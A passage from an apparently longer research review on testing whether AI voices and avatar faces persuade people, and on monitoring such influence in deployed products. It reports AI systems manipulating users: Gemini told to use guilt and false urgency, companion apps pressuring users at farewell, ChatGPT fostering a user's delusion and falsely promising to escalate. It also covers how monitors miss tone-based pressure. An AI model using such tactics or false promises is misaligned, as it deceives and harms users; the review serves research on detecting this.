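If an expressive voice encourages a customer to say more about how she uses her headphones, the model responds to what she says. She then hears different arguments than other customers do. Hamada and Gu discuss this problem for Deskmate, their program that adds a face to a commercial voice AI. An experiment that randomly shows or hides the face measures its total effect, including any changes it causes in what both sides say. A company deciding whether to add a face would want to know this. To find out whether the face itself persuades people, researchers have to keep the content the same, for example by playing everyone the same recording.

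Hamada and Gu warn that researchers undo the benefit of random assignment if they correct for differences in the words afterwards by comparing only people whose conversations were equally long or interesting. For example, if a face encourages shy people to talk, the long conversations in the face group will include shy people, while those in the other group will come mostly from talkative people. The comparison would then be between different kinds of people.

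A fixed script avoids the problem but isn't a conversation. *Believing Anthropomorphism* let people ask preset questions, which feels somewhat more like one. Researchers could also collect real typed conversations, produce the AI's side in each voice, and play the whole exchange to new participants. The words would be natural, but the new participants would be overhearing advice meant for someone else, which might weaken a cue that works by making the listener feel personally addressed.

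Researchers can also keep the conversation live and randomise only the rendering stage, which turns the words into sound and video. In a chained design, the text model can write its reply without information about which voice will speak it. Busby and colleagues' AI phone calls worked roughly like this, with one randomly chosen voice for each call. The words can still differ between voices after the first reply, because the voice may affect how the person answers.

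Choosing the delivery at random for each reply would solve much of this. Conversations about to get a neutral reply would then be the same, on average, as those about to get an expressive one, so researchers could compare how far opinions move immediately after each kind of reply. This would require measuring opinions throughout the conversation. Moore and colleagues built a platform that does this by asking people to rate their belief from 0 to 100 after every message.

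Frequent ratings interrupt the conversation, though, and a voice that keeps switching between flat and lively might sound strange. The method also doesn't suit speech-to-speech models, which produce the words and the tone together. Whatever the method, Hamada and Gu advise researchers to record the version of any commercial service they use, and the date, because updates can change its voice and replies.

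### Checking what people saw and heard

Since a speech model may read the same sentence differently each time, researchers should generate each clip once, save it and play that file to everyone in the group. Software can then measure each clip's pitch, loudness, speed and pauses. For a face, software can estimate the intensity of each action unit, such as how far the lip corners rise, in every frame.

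The two versions of a message should differ only in the features being tested. If the expressive version is also eight seconds longer and two decibels louder, researchers can't attribute its effect to intonation. They can still test a whole style of delivery, as Van Zant and Berger did, if they draw conclusions only about the style as a whole.

Researchers can change a single feature of a voice by editing a recording. *CLEESE* (Burred, Ponsot and colleagues, 2019) describes free software that divides a recording into short segments and changes the pitch, duration or loudness of each. But changing the pitch also shifts the resonances that help give a voice its timbre, and the result sounds unnatural if the pitch moves by more than a few semitones. Stretching a recording can blur its consonants. If researchers edit only the expressive version, listeners may be reacting to these flaws rather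 than to the expression, so the neutral version should go through similar processing.

The measurements can also mislead. In *Multimodal Quantitative Measures for Multiparty Behaviour Evaluation*, Shirekar, Pouw and colleagues (2025) took about 145 half-minute recordings of group conversations, altered people's gestures, timing or pitch, and checked which measures responded. Damping the gestures also lowered a score for how well they kept time with speech, so a researcher who looked only at that score might wrongly conclude that the timing had changed. Similarly, a weaker smile might cross a program's detection threshold later and so appear to start later.

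Test listeners can confirm that people hear a change made to a recording. *The influence of perceived vocal traits on trusting behaviours* used cheerful and neutral recordings because the researchers expected that speakers wouldn't know how to sound "more trustworthy". Twenty-four people rated the recordings for happiness and trustworthiness, and the researchers used the ratings to choose one speaker for an economic game. This kind of check makes an experiment less likely to fail because the cue was too weak, but using only one speaker makes the result harder to generalise.

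Finally, participants may not see or hear the file as intended. For a brief facial expression, the participant's browser should record which frames it displayed and for how long. Van Zant and Berger excluded people who failed a sound check, and did so before showing them any outcome questions. Excluding people later is riskier, because the version they received may have affected whether they failed the check or gave up.

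### Finding patterns from random variations

Researchers can vary pitch at random and work backwards from people's responses to find which patterns matter, without having to guess them in advance. This method is called reverse correlation.

Ponsot, Burred and colleagues (2018), in *Cracking the social code of speech prosody using reverse correlation*, recorded a man and a woman saying "bonjour". Software flattened the pitch and then moved it randomly up or down at six points in the word, which produced hundreds of different melodies. People heard two versions at a time and chose the one that sounded more dominant or, in a separate group, more trustworthy. For each point in the word, the researchers calculated:

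pattern = average pitch of the chosen versions − average pitch of the rejected versions

Random changes that didn't affect listeners' choices tend to cancel out, leaving the pattern that guided those choices. When "bonjour" sounded dominant, its pitch fell gradually on both syllables. When it sounded trustworthy, its pitch rose quickly on the second syllable. Men and women responded to similar patterns.

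*Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker* (Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to loudness and duration. Twenty French-speaking listeners heard 880 pairs of made-up words in each of two sessions, a week apart. In one session they chose the speaker who sounded more certain, and in the other the one who sounded more dishonest. The patterns of pitch, loudness and duration behind the two judgments were nearly the same. Speakers sounded less certain and less honest if their pitch rose, their syllables began more quietly and they spoke more slowly.

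To check consistency, the researchers repeated a tenth of the pairs without telling the participants. People gave the same answer 70% of the time for certainty and 66% for honesty, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The calculation will produce some pattern even from random answers, so researchers have to test the result on new people and new words. When Ponsot and colleagues did this, the dominance pattern also worked on other two-syllable words, but the trustworthiness pattern did not. Goupil and colleagues applied their patterns at three strengths to recordings. Ratings of certainty changed steadily with the strength of the pattern, but ratings of honesty did not in a version where the researchers said the speakers might be bluffing at poker.

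A voice that sounds certain may still not persuade anyone, but applying reverse correlation directly to persuasion would require many participants, because nobody can make 880 meaningful decisions about headphones the way they can judge 880 pairs of words. Suppose that raising the pitch at one point by one standard deviation of the random variation changes the share of people who choose the recommended headphones by one percentage point. Detecting that change would take about 20,000 choices. A more efficient approach is to use people's impressions to find a few promising patterns, then test whether those patterns affect choices in a same-words experiment.

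### Testing whether people noticed

A detection test is stricter than asking people whether they noticed a cue. After the main task, participants hear or see a series of clips, half of which contain the cue, and say for each whether it was there. A hit is a "yes" when the cue was present, and a false alarm is a "yes" when it was absent. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain how to calculate people's ability to tell the clips apart, which psychologists call d′ ("d-prime"):

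d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(60%) is about 0.25, so someone with 60% hits and 50% false alarms has a d′ of about 0.25, slightly better than guessing.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signal Detection Theory* explains that d′ has the advantage of separating the ability to detect something from a general tendency to answer yes. Judged by hits alone, someone with 90% hits and 85% false alarms seems to notice almost every cue, but their d′ is only about 0.25.

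With 50 clips of each kind, one person's d′ of 0.25 has a standard error of about 0.25, so that person may be guessing. Averaging over 100 people cuts the standard error to about 0.025, which is enough to show that the group detects the cue slightly better than chance on average, but not enough to show which members can detect it.

This imprecision undermines a common way of showing unconscious influence, in which researchers select people who scored no better than chance and check whether the cue still affected them. *Progressing, not regressing* explains that some of these people could detect the cue but had bad luck on the test. For example, if everyone has a 55% chance of getting each clip right, about 41% of people will get ten or fewer right out of 20 and seem unaware. Even with 100 clips, about 18% will get 50 or fewer right. Any effect in the "unaware" group could therefore come from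 people who noticed the cue. *Regressive research* describes researchers selecting single trials in the same way, keeping only those on which people reported seeing nothing.

It is safer to use a separate group to find a duration or strength that people can't detect, then include everyone in the main experiment. Even then, people may pay a different amount of attention to a face during a detection test than while choosing headphones. *In Search of an Integrative Method to Study Unconscious Processing* also questions whether d′ fully measures awareness.

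Participants can notice a cue without recognising that it influenced them, so researchers should ask about the two separately. After participants choose their headphones, researchers could ask them what they thought of the message, then whether anything about the voice or face stood out, and then whether it affected their choice. The detection test should come last because it reveals what the experiment is about. Van Zant and Berger asked whether it was obvious that the speaker was trying to persuade, but the answers don't show whether listeners thought the tone had affected them.

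### How many people it takes

The usual formula for comparing two groups of equal size is:

n per group = 16 × variance ÷ difference²

To estimate how many people each group needs, researchers can multiply the variance of the ratings (the square of the standard deviation) by 16, then divide by the square of the smallest difference they want to detect. With this many people, they have about an 80% chance of finding a real effect of that size at the usual threshold for significance. For example, if ratings of a pair of headphones have a standard deviation of 20 points and the researchers want to detect a two-point difference, they need 16 × 400 ÷ 4 = 1,600 people per group.

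Asking for a rating beforehand can reduce this number considerably, because much of the variation comes from people's existing opinions. If the ratings before and after have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the first removes 0.8², or 64%, of the variance. The researchers then need only 576 people per group, or 2,880 for all five groups. However, people may stick to their first rating to seem consistent.

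The five versions involve four planned comparisons, and each one adds to the chance of a false positive. Using a stricter significance threshold to account for this raises the total to about 4,000.

Showing that one thing changes the effect of another takes far more people than showing a single effect. To test whether a warning removes the effect of an expressive voice, researchers need four groups, with a neutral or expressive voice and with or without a warning. They then compare the voice's effect with and without the warning. Each effect is estimated from only half of the participants, which doubles the standard error of the comparison, so detecting a difference of the same size takes four times as many people. With the early rating, detecting a two-point effect takes 1,152 people in total, showing that a warning removes it takes 4,608, and showing that a warning halves it takes 18,432.

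The same calculation helps interpret Van Zant and Berger's finding that disclosure did not reduce the effect of a persuasive voice. Their second experiment found an effect of 0.18 standard deviations among 1,104 listeners. The experiment would have needed almost 4,000 listeners to reliably show that disclosure removed an effect of that size, and almost 16,000 to show that disclosure halved it.

The first experiment's sample size was based on an expected effect of 0.4 standard deviations, roughly the average in published social psychology, but the observed effect was 0.15. If 0.15 is the true effect, an experiment of that size had only about an even chance of detecting it.

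Small experiments also tend to exaggerate the effects they find. An experiment with two groups of 18 people can reliably detect only differences of about 0.94 standard deviations or more, so a smaller effect will usually reach significance only when chance inflates the estimate. This is one reason to be cautious about Zhang and colleagues' 36-person study of manipulative voices. Testing each person several times makes a small study more precise but doesn't make its sample more representative.

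### Showing that a cue makes no difference

Researchers need an equivalence test to show that any effect of a cue is too small to matter, because a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that the cue has no effect. They decide in advance what size of effect would be too small to matter, such as anything under two points, and calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the groups. If the whole interval lies between −2 and 2, they can conclude that any effect is smaller than two points. With the early rating, this takes about 620 people per group if the true effect is zero.

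The Dublin museum experiment on a smiling avatar had nearly 600 visitors. If half of them saw a smiling face, a confidence interval of this kind would extend about 0.13 standard deviations on either side of the estimate, without adjusting for earlier opinions. The experiment could therefore rule out a large benefit from smiling but not a small one.

Claims that people can't detect a cue need the same kind of test. Researchers would have to show that d′ is below some small value chosen in advance, not merely that it isn't significantly above zero.

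### Choosing what to measure

A cue can affect what people think of a speaker without affecting what they do, so a study of persuasion should measure several outcomes. *How do voice acoustics affect the perceived trustworthiness of a speaker*, a systematic review, found 13 studies of trust in adult human voices, all of which used explicit measures such as rating scales.

| Outcome | Example | Main difficulty |
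|---|---|---|
| Attitude | Rating of the headphones from 0 to 100 | People can change a rating at no cost |
| Choice | Which pair they would like to receive | One choice per person gives little information |
| Money | How much of a bonus they would give up for that pair | The sums are usually small |
| Persistence | The same rating a month later | Some people don't come back |
| Accuracy | A true-or-false quiz about the headphones | The message has to contain errors, or people need to hear false claims elsewhere |

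*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* is a good example of how to measure several of these together. In nine experiments, 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India talked to Gemini 3 Pro or read cards about a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. The researchers recorded whether people's beliefs strengthened or reversed. They then invited people to act, for example by signing a petition or asking to see a financial adviser, and to give up or risk part of a cash bonus.

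Whether the AI had a significant effect often depended on which outcome was measured. In the policy experiments, people who talked to the AI changed their beliefs and signed petitions more than those who read the cards, but the two groups did not differ significantly in donations. In the investment experiments, the AI changed beliefs and made people more likely to risk bonus money, but it did not significantly affect whether they asked to see an adviser.

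People's own estimates of how much they have changed are a poor substitute for ratings before and after. In Frantzi and colleagues' spoken conversations about feminism, people were poor judges of how much the AI had influenced them. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italians talked to one of four models once a week for four weeks. After each conversation, they rated how strongly they held their original view and how much the AI had changed it, then divided an imaginary €100 between themselves and a charity. Everyone talked to an AI, so the study can't separate the AI's influence from the effect of thinking about the topic every week.

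Longer experiments can also lose many participants. In the Italian study, the researchers invited 2,545 people, and 814 completed all four weeks. If people who find an expressive voice irritating are more likely to drop out, the results will overstate how well the voice works. Researchers should compare dropout between groups and try to measure the final outcome even for people who stopped early.

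Accuracy is the outcome most closely connected to manipulation, and d′ is useful here too. Accepting a true claim counts as a hit, and accepting a false one as a false alarm. Suppose people who hear a neutral voice accept 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones, while those who hear an expressive voice accept 88% and 53%. d′ is about 1.1 in both groups, so the expressive voice has made people more willing to accept claims, whether true or false, without making them better at telling the two apart. In a study that counted only the true claims people accepted, the expressive voice would appear to improve accuracy.

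### How often a model uses a cue and how well it works

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from how well they work, because the tactics a model uses most often may not be the most effective.

The researchers gave two versions of Gemini the same hidden goal. They told one to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, and told the other not to deceive people or invent information. They compared another AI model's judgements with human labels, then used that model to label the tactics in the public policy conversations. The version told to manipulate used at least one tactic in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the other version.

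Despite this large difference, the two versions were about equally effective at changing policy opinions and getting people to sign petitions. The version told to manipulate did better on some measures in the other domains, namely strengthening people's beliefs about investments and getting them to switch to the other health supplement.

People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the AI appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to do so when it disparaged other groups or made them doubt their surroundings, such as the information available. But the researchers didn't randomly assign the individual tactics, so the AI may have used guilt mainly with people who were already resisting. They also tested many correlations without correcting for the number of tests.

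A study of voices could use the same two steps. Researchers would first give a speaking model a sales target, with or without an instruction to use emotional pressure, and count how often its voice becomes urgent or its avatar looks worried. They would need sound and video for this, not just a transcript. They would then apply the tones the model used to fixed words and randomly assign people to hear them. Random assignment would show whether the tones persuade people, even if the model had used them only with certain customers.

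### Can simulated listeners replace people?

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use AI models to play the listeners. A model that reads only text can't play this role in a same-words experiment, because every version has the same transcript. The simulated listener would have to take in sound and video, and researchers would have to show that it responds to voices and faces as people do.

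Even for text, simulated listeners can behave differently from people. Moore and colleagues had an AI judge rate from 0 to 100 how human conversations and belief changes seemed. Real people scored 80, while an ordinary language model told to act as a listener scored about 65. A simulation that stored its beliefs as a network of linked probabilities and updated them after each argument scored 81. But the judge was itself an AI, and a simulation that produces realistic conversations may still not predict which of two messages works better.

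The choice of simulation can change the conclusion. When a deliberately naive persuader argued for a position, the ordinary language model moved slightly towards that position, while the more elaborate simulation moved slightly away from it. The ranking of leading AI persuaders also depended on which simulation the researchers used.

Simulated users can also change how the persuader behaves. In the DeepMind study, Gemini used manipulative tactics more often with simulated users than with real people, probably because simulated users and real people behave differently in conversation. Counting tactics in simulated conversations could therefore give a misleading estimate of how often real users would encounter them.

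Researchers could validate a simulation for voices by testing the five versions of the headphones message on both people and simulated listeners, using scripts and voices that were not used to build the simulation. The simulation would have to predict how the versions differ in their effects on people, including when a cue makes no difference. Otherwise, its results might only reflect a claim in its training text, such as that confident speakers are persuasive, and be mistaken for evidence. Until a simulation passes such a test, simulated listeners are more useful for finding faulty scripts and software before people take part.

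### Consent and debriefing

Telling participants in advance that an experiment is about tone of voice would make them listen for it. Researchers can instead ask people to agree to hear persuasive messages, tell them that some details will be revealed only at the end, and let them withdraw their data once they know those details. Disclosing the attempt to persuade need not ruin the experiment, since Van Zant and Berger still found an effect when speakers said they wanted to convince the listener.

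Debriefing should correct any false impressions. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, the charities, investment funds and supplements were all fictitious. At the end, participants watched a video, read an explanation and had to take a quiz on it. The quiz tests whether people understood the explanation, but someone can know that a supplement doesn't exist and still think more favourably of that type of supplement than before the experiment. Researchers can check for this by asking for people's opinions again after the debriefing.

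Researchers can't easily measure whether an effect lasts without leaving people misled in the meantime. They can't tell how long the effect would have lasted if they debrief people immediately, but people may act on what they heard if the debrief is delayed, as it was for a week in OpenAI's 2024 voice test. Delay does less harm when the message is accurate and only the delivery varies, which is another reason to test tone on true statements. Researchers who want to test false claims can debrief people immediately and measure accuracy only in the first session.

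Researchers need separate permission to record participants' faces and voices, but many experiments don't require such recordings. Deskmate, for example, animates its avatar from the AI's voice without using the participant's microphone.

Ethics also limits what experiments can reveal about serious harm. The DeepMind researchers write that causing real harm in an experiment would be indefensible, so they used small bonuses and invented products. Researchers can't ethically test whether a warm voice can persuade a lonely person to take out an expensive loan, though they can test whether it sells headphones.

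## How could such influence be monitored in deployed products?

To monitor this kind of influence, a company would have to record how its system sounded and looked, and compare that with what users did. A transcript isn't enough, because conversations with identical words can differ in tone and expression. Suppose a customer tries to cancel her subscription to a meal-planning app and it replies, "You'll lose your saved recipes. Do you still want to cancel?" This is a useful warning in a matter-of-fact voice, but an attempt to make her feel guilty if the voice sounds hurt and the avatar's face falls.

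Most of the monitoring that companies and researchers had described by late 2026 relies on words. The three methods below (screening, holdout groups and scripted callers) are therefore mainly proposals, though researchers have tried parts of each.

### What companies check now

OpenAI checks what users say to GPT-Live and what the model generates during the conversation. If the software detects potentially unsafe content, it can steer the reply, play a spoken safety message or end the call. OpenAI also applies the monitoring and enforcement systems it uses for text. The model's system card includes scores for how well it handles emotional reliance on AI, but no measure of its tone. In *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), OpenAI promised longer-term monitoring of emotional reliance after launch, without specifying whether this would cover tone. More than 150 million people a week were then using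 ChatGPT's voice and dictation features.

Software can analyse sound during a call. In 2024, OpenAI ran its moderation software on transcripts of GPT-4o's speech, but the program that checked whether the model was using an approved voice analysed the audio itself. About 96% of that program's alarms were correct in English and 95% in other languages. Monitoring tone would be harder because there is no agreed standard for how warm a model should sound, whereas the voice check has the approved voice as a fixed target.

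Large studies of real use have also relied on words. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used automated classifiers to search transcripts of voice conversations for signs such as pet names and expressions of affection. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for cases where the AI might distort someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

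Tools on the user's side can have the same blind spot. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes software that warns people about manipulative patterns in AI conversations. The software looks for brand bias by checking whether one option gets several sentences and the other only one, or whether one is described with clearly warmer adjectives. It would not flag a voice that read two equally long, equally flattering descriptions but sounded delighted during only one of them.

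### What to record instead

| Record | Example | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery settings | "Warm and slightly slower", or a smile at 40% strength | How the reply actually sounded or looked |
| Features of the delivered audio and video | Pitch, loudness, speed, pauses and the position of the lip corners | Whether the user responded to them |
| User decisions | Purchases, refunds, cancellations and time spent after saying goodbye | What caused the decision |

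Settings, such as a speech model's style instruction or the numbers that control an avatar's face, are the easiest records to keep. A company could save them with the time, the model version and any label the system gave the user, such as "hesitant". The label could show that the system chose its tone in response to the user's doubt.

But the same style instruction can produce different-sounding speech, so a log of settings doesn't reliably show what the user heard. *Hear2Act* (2026), a test of when tone should change an assistant's actions, first checked that the intended distinction had survived speech synthesis. Companies would need a similar check. A speech-to-speech model may have no separate style instruction for each reply, in which case the audio is the only record of its tone. For an avatar, the user's device would ideally record which frames it displayed.

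User decisions are more informative than ratings. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Complaints are also likely to miss much of the problem, since participants in Zhang and colleagues' study often failed to notice a manipulative voice.

Time spent is also ambiguous, because a longer conversation doesn't necessarily mean a more satisfied user. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports an experiment in which people said goodbye to a text chatbot and received one of six replies. They stayed for another 16 seconds on average after an ordinary farewell, and 98 seconds after "before you go, I want to say one more thing". Curiosity helped explain the extra time after that reply, but enjoyment did not explain it for any of the replies.

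Regret is closer to what a monitor should measure. Sharma and colleagues looked for it in remarks such as "it wasn't me" from people who had sent messages the AI wrote for them. They consider their counts a lower bound, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. A company could instead ask a random sample of customers a month after a purchase whether they would make the same choice again.

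### Screening for changes of tone around requests

A screening program would look for changes in the AI's voice or face that cluster around moments when the company has something to gain. It could work in four steps:

1. Find each point where the system asks for money, personal data or permission, or where the user tries to leave.
2. Measure the AI's voice and face for about ten seconds around that point, and compare them with the rest of the same conversation.
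3. Do the same for similar moments when the company gains nothing, such as reading back an address or confirming a cancellation.
4. Average the differences over thousands of conversations.

Explicit goodbyes are easy to find. De Freitas and colleagues searched three chatbot datasets for 60 common expressions, such as "gtg", and found at least one in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, depending on the dataset. A monitoring program would also need to detect when people leave in other ways, for example by opening the cancellation page.

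Averaging over many calls makes very small changes visible. If the voice becomes softer by a tenth of a standard deviation when it asks for payment, nobody could detect the change in one call. But with 10,000 payment requests and 10,000 comparison moments, the standard error of the difference is about 0.014 standard deviations, so the change would be obvious. This would show how the product tends to behave, but not whether any particular conversation was manipulative.

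The words themselves could cause such a change, since any good speaker stresses a price. To check, the company could have the same voice reread the sentences with default settings and no information about the customer. If the live version was softer than the rereading only after customers had hesitated, the wording couldn't explain the difference. The change might still be benign, as when a voice slows down for a bank account number to help the listener, so someone has to look at what the change does as well as when it happens.

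An AI model used to judge the tone of calls may base its answer on the words instead. In an example from *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026), OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2 classified an Australian accent as Italian when the speaker read a script with Italian references, and it cited features of the sound that weren't there. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) proposes testing AI judges with recordings that isolate the tone, to see whether they use it. Measuring pitch and loudness directly is cruder, but the results don't depend on what the script means.

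Screening has a large gap, though. A voice that is equally persuasive from the first word to the last has no change to detect.

### Why most alarms would be false

A company might also want to flag individual conversations for people to review. Suppose it handles one million conversations, of which 1,000 are manipulative. Its detector catches 90% of the manipulative ones (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of the others (its false-alarm rate):

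correct alarms = 90% × 1,000 = 900

false alarms = 1% × 999,000 = 9,990

share of alarms that are correct = 900 ÷ 10,890 ≈ 8%

The detector seems accurate, yet about 11 of every 12 alarms are false because ordinary conversations outnumber manipulative ones 999 to 1. One in a thousand (0.1%) is a reasonable rate to assume, since Sharma and colleagues found a severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076% of Claude conversations, although they measured a different problem and only in text.

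If a reviewer needs six minutes to listen to each flagged conversation, 10,890 alarms take 1,089 hours, or about 27 weeks of full-time work. At 100 million conversations a day, reviewers would face more than a million alarms daily. Even for text, OpenAI already has too few people to keep pace with the disturbing material in millions of ChatGPT messages, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*.

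A second automated check could filter out false alarms. If it kept 90% of the correct alarms and 5% of the false ones, reviewers would receive about 1,310 conversations, of which 810 (62%) would be manipulative. But this works only if the two checks make different mistakes. If both confuse excitement with pressure, the second will let through many of the first one's false alarms. Sharma and colleagues used a small model to discard irrelevant conversations and a larger one to rate the rest. The small model also discarded slightly more than 10% of the relevant conversations, so the larger model did not rate them.

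Because so many alarms are false, a company shouldn't treat an alarm as proof of manipulation. To learn how common the problem is, it can listen to a random sample instead of reviewing every alarm. A sample of 1,000 would show that about 8% were correct, give or take two percentage points.

The number of alarms is a poor guide to whether manipulation is increasing. In this example, a doubling of manipulative conversations would add 890 alarms, while a voice update that raised the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.1% would add 999. The company would have to remeasure the false-alarm rate after every update.

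Missed cases are even harder to count. Only 100 of the 989,110 conversations that the detector did not flag are manipulative, so a reviewer who listened to a random sample of 1,000 would probably find none. The company could estimate how many the detector misses by running it on recordings of voices that people have already judged manipulative.

Better detection is useful only if the company acts on the results. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT, which encouraged him for nearly a month to believe that the world's fate was in his hands. OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in those conversations. When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report what had happened, it falsely promised to escalate the conversation within OpenAI.

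### Comparing users with a holdout group

A company can use a holdout group to detect the effect of a voice that is persuasive all the time. It would randomly assign a small share of users, perhaps 5%, to a version with neutral delivery for several months. It would then compare the two groups' purchases, refunds, complaints and answers to a later question about regret, including data from everyone who stopped using the product.

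Suppose 10,000 of every 100,000 users in the holdout group buy an upgrade and 1,000 ask for a refund. Of every 100,000 who hear the expressive voice, 12,000 buy and 2,000 ask for a refund. The expressive voice produced 2,000 extra purchases and 1,000 extra refunds. If it did not make the other buyers more likely to ask for a refund, half of the extra sales ended in one, compared with a tenth of sales in the holdout group. That would be strong evidence that the voice was selling upgrades to people who didn't want them. If only 200 of the extra buyers had asked for refunds, the voice might just have explained the upgrade better.

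Detecting changes in rare outcomes requires large groups. If one in 1,000 holdout users complains, detecting a doubling of that rate takes about 24,000 people in each group. A company with millions of users could easily manage this, but a small one would have to rely on purchases and refunds, which are more common.

Random assignment is essential, because people who like emotional conversation may choose expressive products. Phang and colleagues found that most of the emotional signs they measured were three to ten times as common in ChatGPT voice conversations as in text ones. When they randomly assigned people to voice or text, they found no clear evidence of such a difference.

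That experiment, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), is also the closest precedent for a holdout group. For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. Those with the engaging voice used it for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. The researchers measured loneliness and dependence rather than purchases, and their participants were paid volunteers.

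The experiment can't isolate the effect of tone, because the instructions for the engaging voice changed its words as well as its intonation. A company with a chained system could keep the words the same by changing only the speech stage. Among people who used ChatGPT heavily, those with the neutral voice socialised less and showed more problematic use than those who typed. The neutral voice also failed to offer support more often than the engaging voice, in 12.6% of messages compared with 8.3%. A holdout group should therefore get a plain but friendly voice, and the company should check that this group isn't worse off.

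Companies already compare versions of their products in this way to increase sales, so the main obstacles are motive and consent. Phang and colleagues argue that users should be informed about experiments on emotional well-being and opt in to them. A company could invite users to join and randomly assign those who agree, but it would learn only about people willing to take part. No provider appears to have published results from a holdout group for tone or facial expression.

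### Calling with a script

Outside auditors can test a product by calling it, even though they usually can't see the company's logs or assign its users to experimental groups. They could record one script in several moods or apparent ages, use each recording in hundreds of calls, and compare what the system offered each caller and how its voice and face changed. If a shopping assistant sounded more urgent with a confused caller than with a confident one who used the same words, the auditors could ask the company to explain the difference.

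De Freitas and colleagues ran a typed version of this audit on six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, using new accounts or fresh conversations so earlier chats would not affect the results. Two people then classified the replies.

| App | Farewell replies that were manipulative |
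|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The audit score of Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, suggests that companion apps don't have to pressure people to stay. However, the audit covered only text. A similar audit of spoken conversations might find that an app whose words are harmless uses a sad voice whenever someone leaves.

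Auditors have begun to use scripted voices too, mostly to test whether systems respond to distress or treat callers with some accents worse. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* tested four live systems from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba. In a welfare call, all four ended the conversation routinely in all five runs when the caller was crying, just as they did when the caller was calm. Five listeners had confirmed that they could hear the intended emotion in every recording.

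This result is partly reassuring, since a system that ignores distress can't exploit it. But the figures cover only the systems' decisions, and their tone could have changed while their decisions stayed the same. Five runs are also very few, since a system that behaves the same way in all five might still behave differently in as many as 45% of calls. Auditors would need about 700 calls for each type of caller to detect a rise in high-pressure replies from 10% to 15%.

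If a system treats all callers alike, auditors also need to know whether it failed to detect their mood or detected it but didn't use it. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) separates these cases. The study combined neutral or frustrated wording with a neutral or frustrated voice, then used the same clips to test whether each model perceived the frustration and whether its behaviour changed. A system that detects distress but doesn't act on it could start to exploit it after an update, so auditors should check it more often.

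Voice cloning makes it easy to test a product with many kinds of caller. *From Seeing it to Experiencing it* (2026), a study of bias in speech systems, used the same 40 questions in 12 cloned voices, one male and one female for each of six accents. Auditors could do the same with voices that sound elderly, drunk or tired.

However, tests with new accounts can miss behavior that depends on a user's history. For example, an AI companion might infer over several months that a user is lonely, and a ten-minute call from a new account would not trigger any behavior based on that inference. Auditors could keep some accounts active for months or ask users to donate recordings.

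Outside testing can attract attention even when a company doesn't take part. In October, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that Common Sense Media had tested ChatGPT for Teens extensively and found that it failed in five key areas.

### Privacy and people who express themselves differently

A company that stores recordings to protect users also creates a new danger for them. Voices and faces can identify people, and a thief could clone both from stolen recordings. The company might also be tempted to use the recordings to train a more persuasive model.

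The company could avoid much of the privacy risk by storing the AI's side of the conversation and deleting the user's, because the screening program needs the AI's voice and face more than the user's. The AI's side would still reveal private matters, such as a medical diagnosis if the assistant says "I'm sorry about your diagnosis."

To reduce the risk further, the user's phone could extract the features and send only a few numbers for each reply, such as the AI's average pitch, speaking speed and strength of smile. If monitoring requires the user's reaction, the phone could send a label such as "long pause" instead of the audio. Phang and colleagues did something similar on OpenAI's servers, running automated classifiers on the transcripts and keeping only the category labels. The phone should not send measures of timbre, which could help identify the speaker.

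Deleting recordings quickly limits the damage from a leak but makes late complaints harder to investigate. A customer may realise only after three months that an assistant pressured her. One compromise would be to delete recordings after a week unless the user reports a problem, and to keep the settings and measurements for a year. Those records would still show that the voice slowed down and softened when she hesitated, but the recording itself would be gone.

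Monitoring can also misjudge people. Someone with Parkinson's disease may show little expression, a person who stammers may pause without feeling doubtful, and a tone that sounds urgent in one language may be ordinary in another. A program that relied on typical reactions could miss pressure on these users or raise false alarms. It would help to compare each person with their own earlier behaviour, and to base alarms on changes in the AI's delivery instead of guesses about what the user felt.

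These problems still need testing. Phang and colleagues analysed only English conversations. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* relies mainly on synthetic speech and calls for tests with more speakers, languages and recording conditions. OpenAI acknowledged that its check for unapproved voices might cut off more conversations than necessary in languages other than English. A company should therefore measure its false-alarm rate separately for each language and for disabled users who consent.

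### Systems that no provider can monitor

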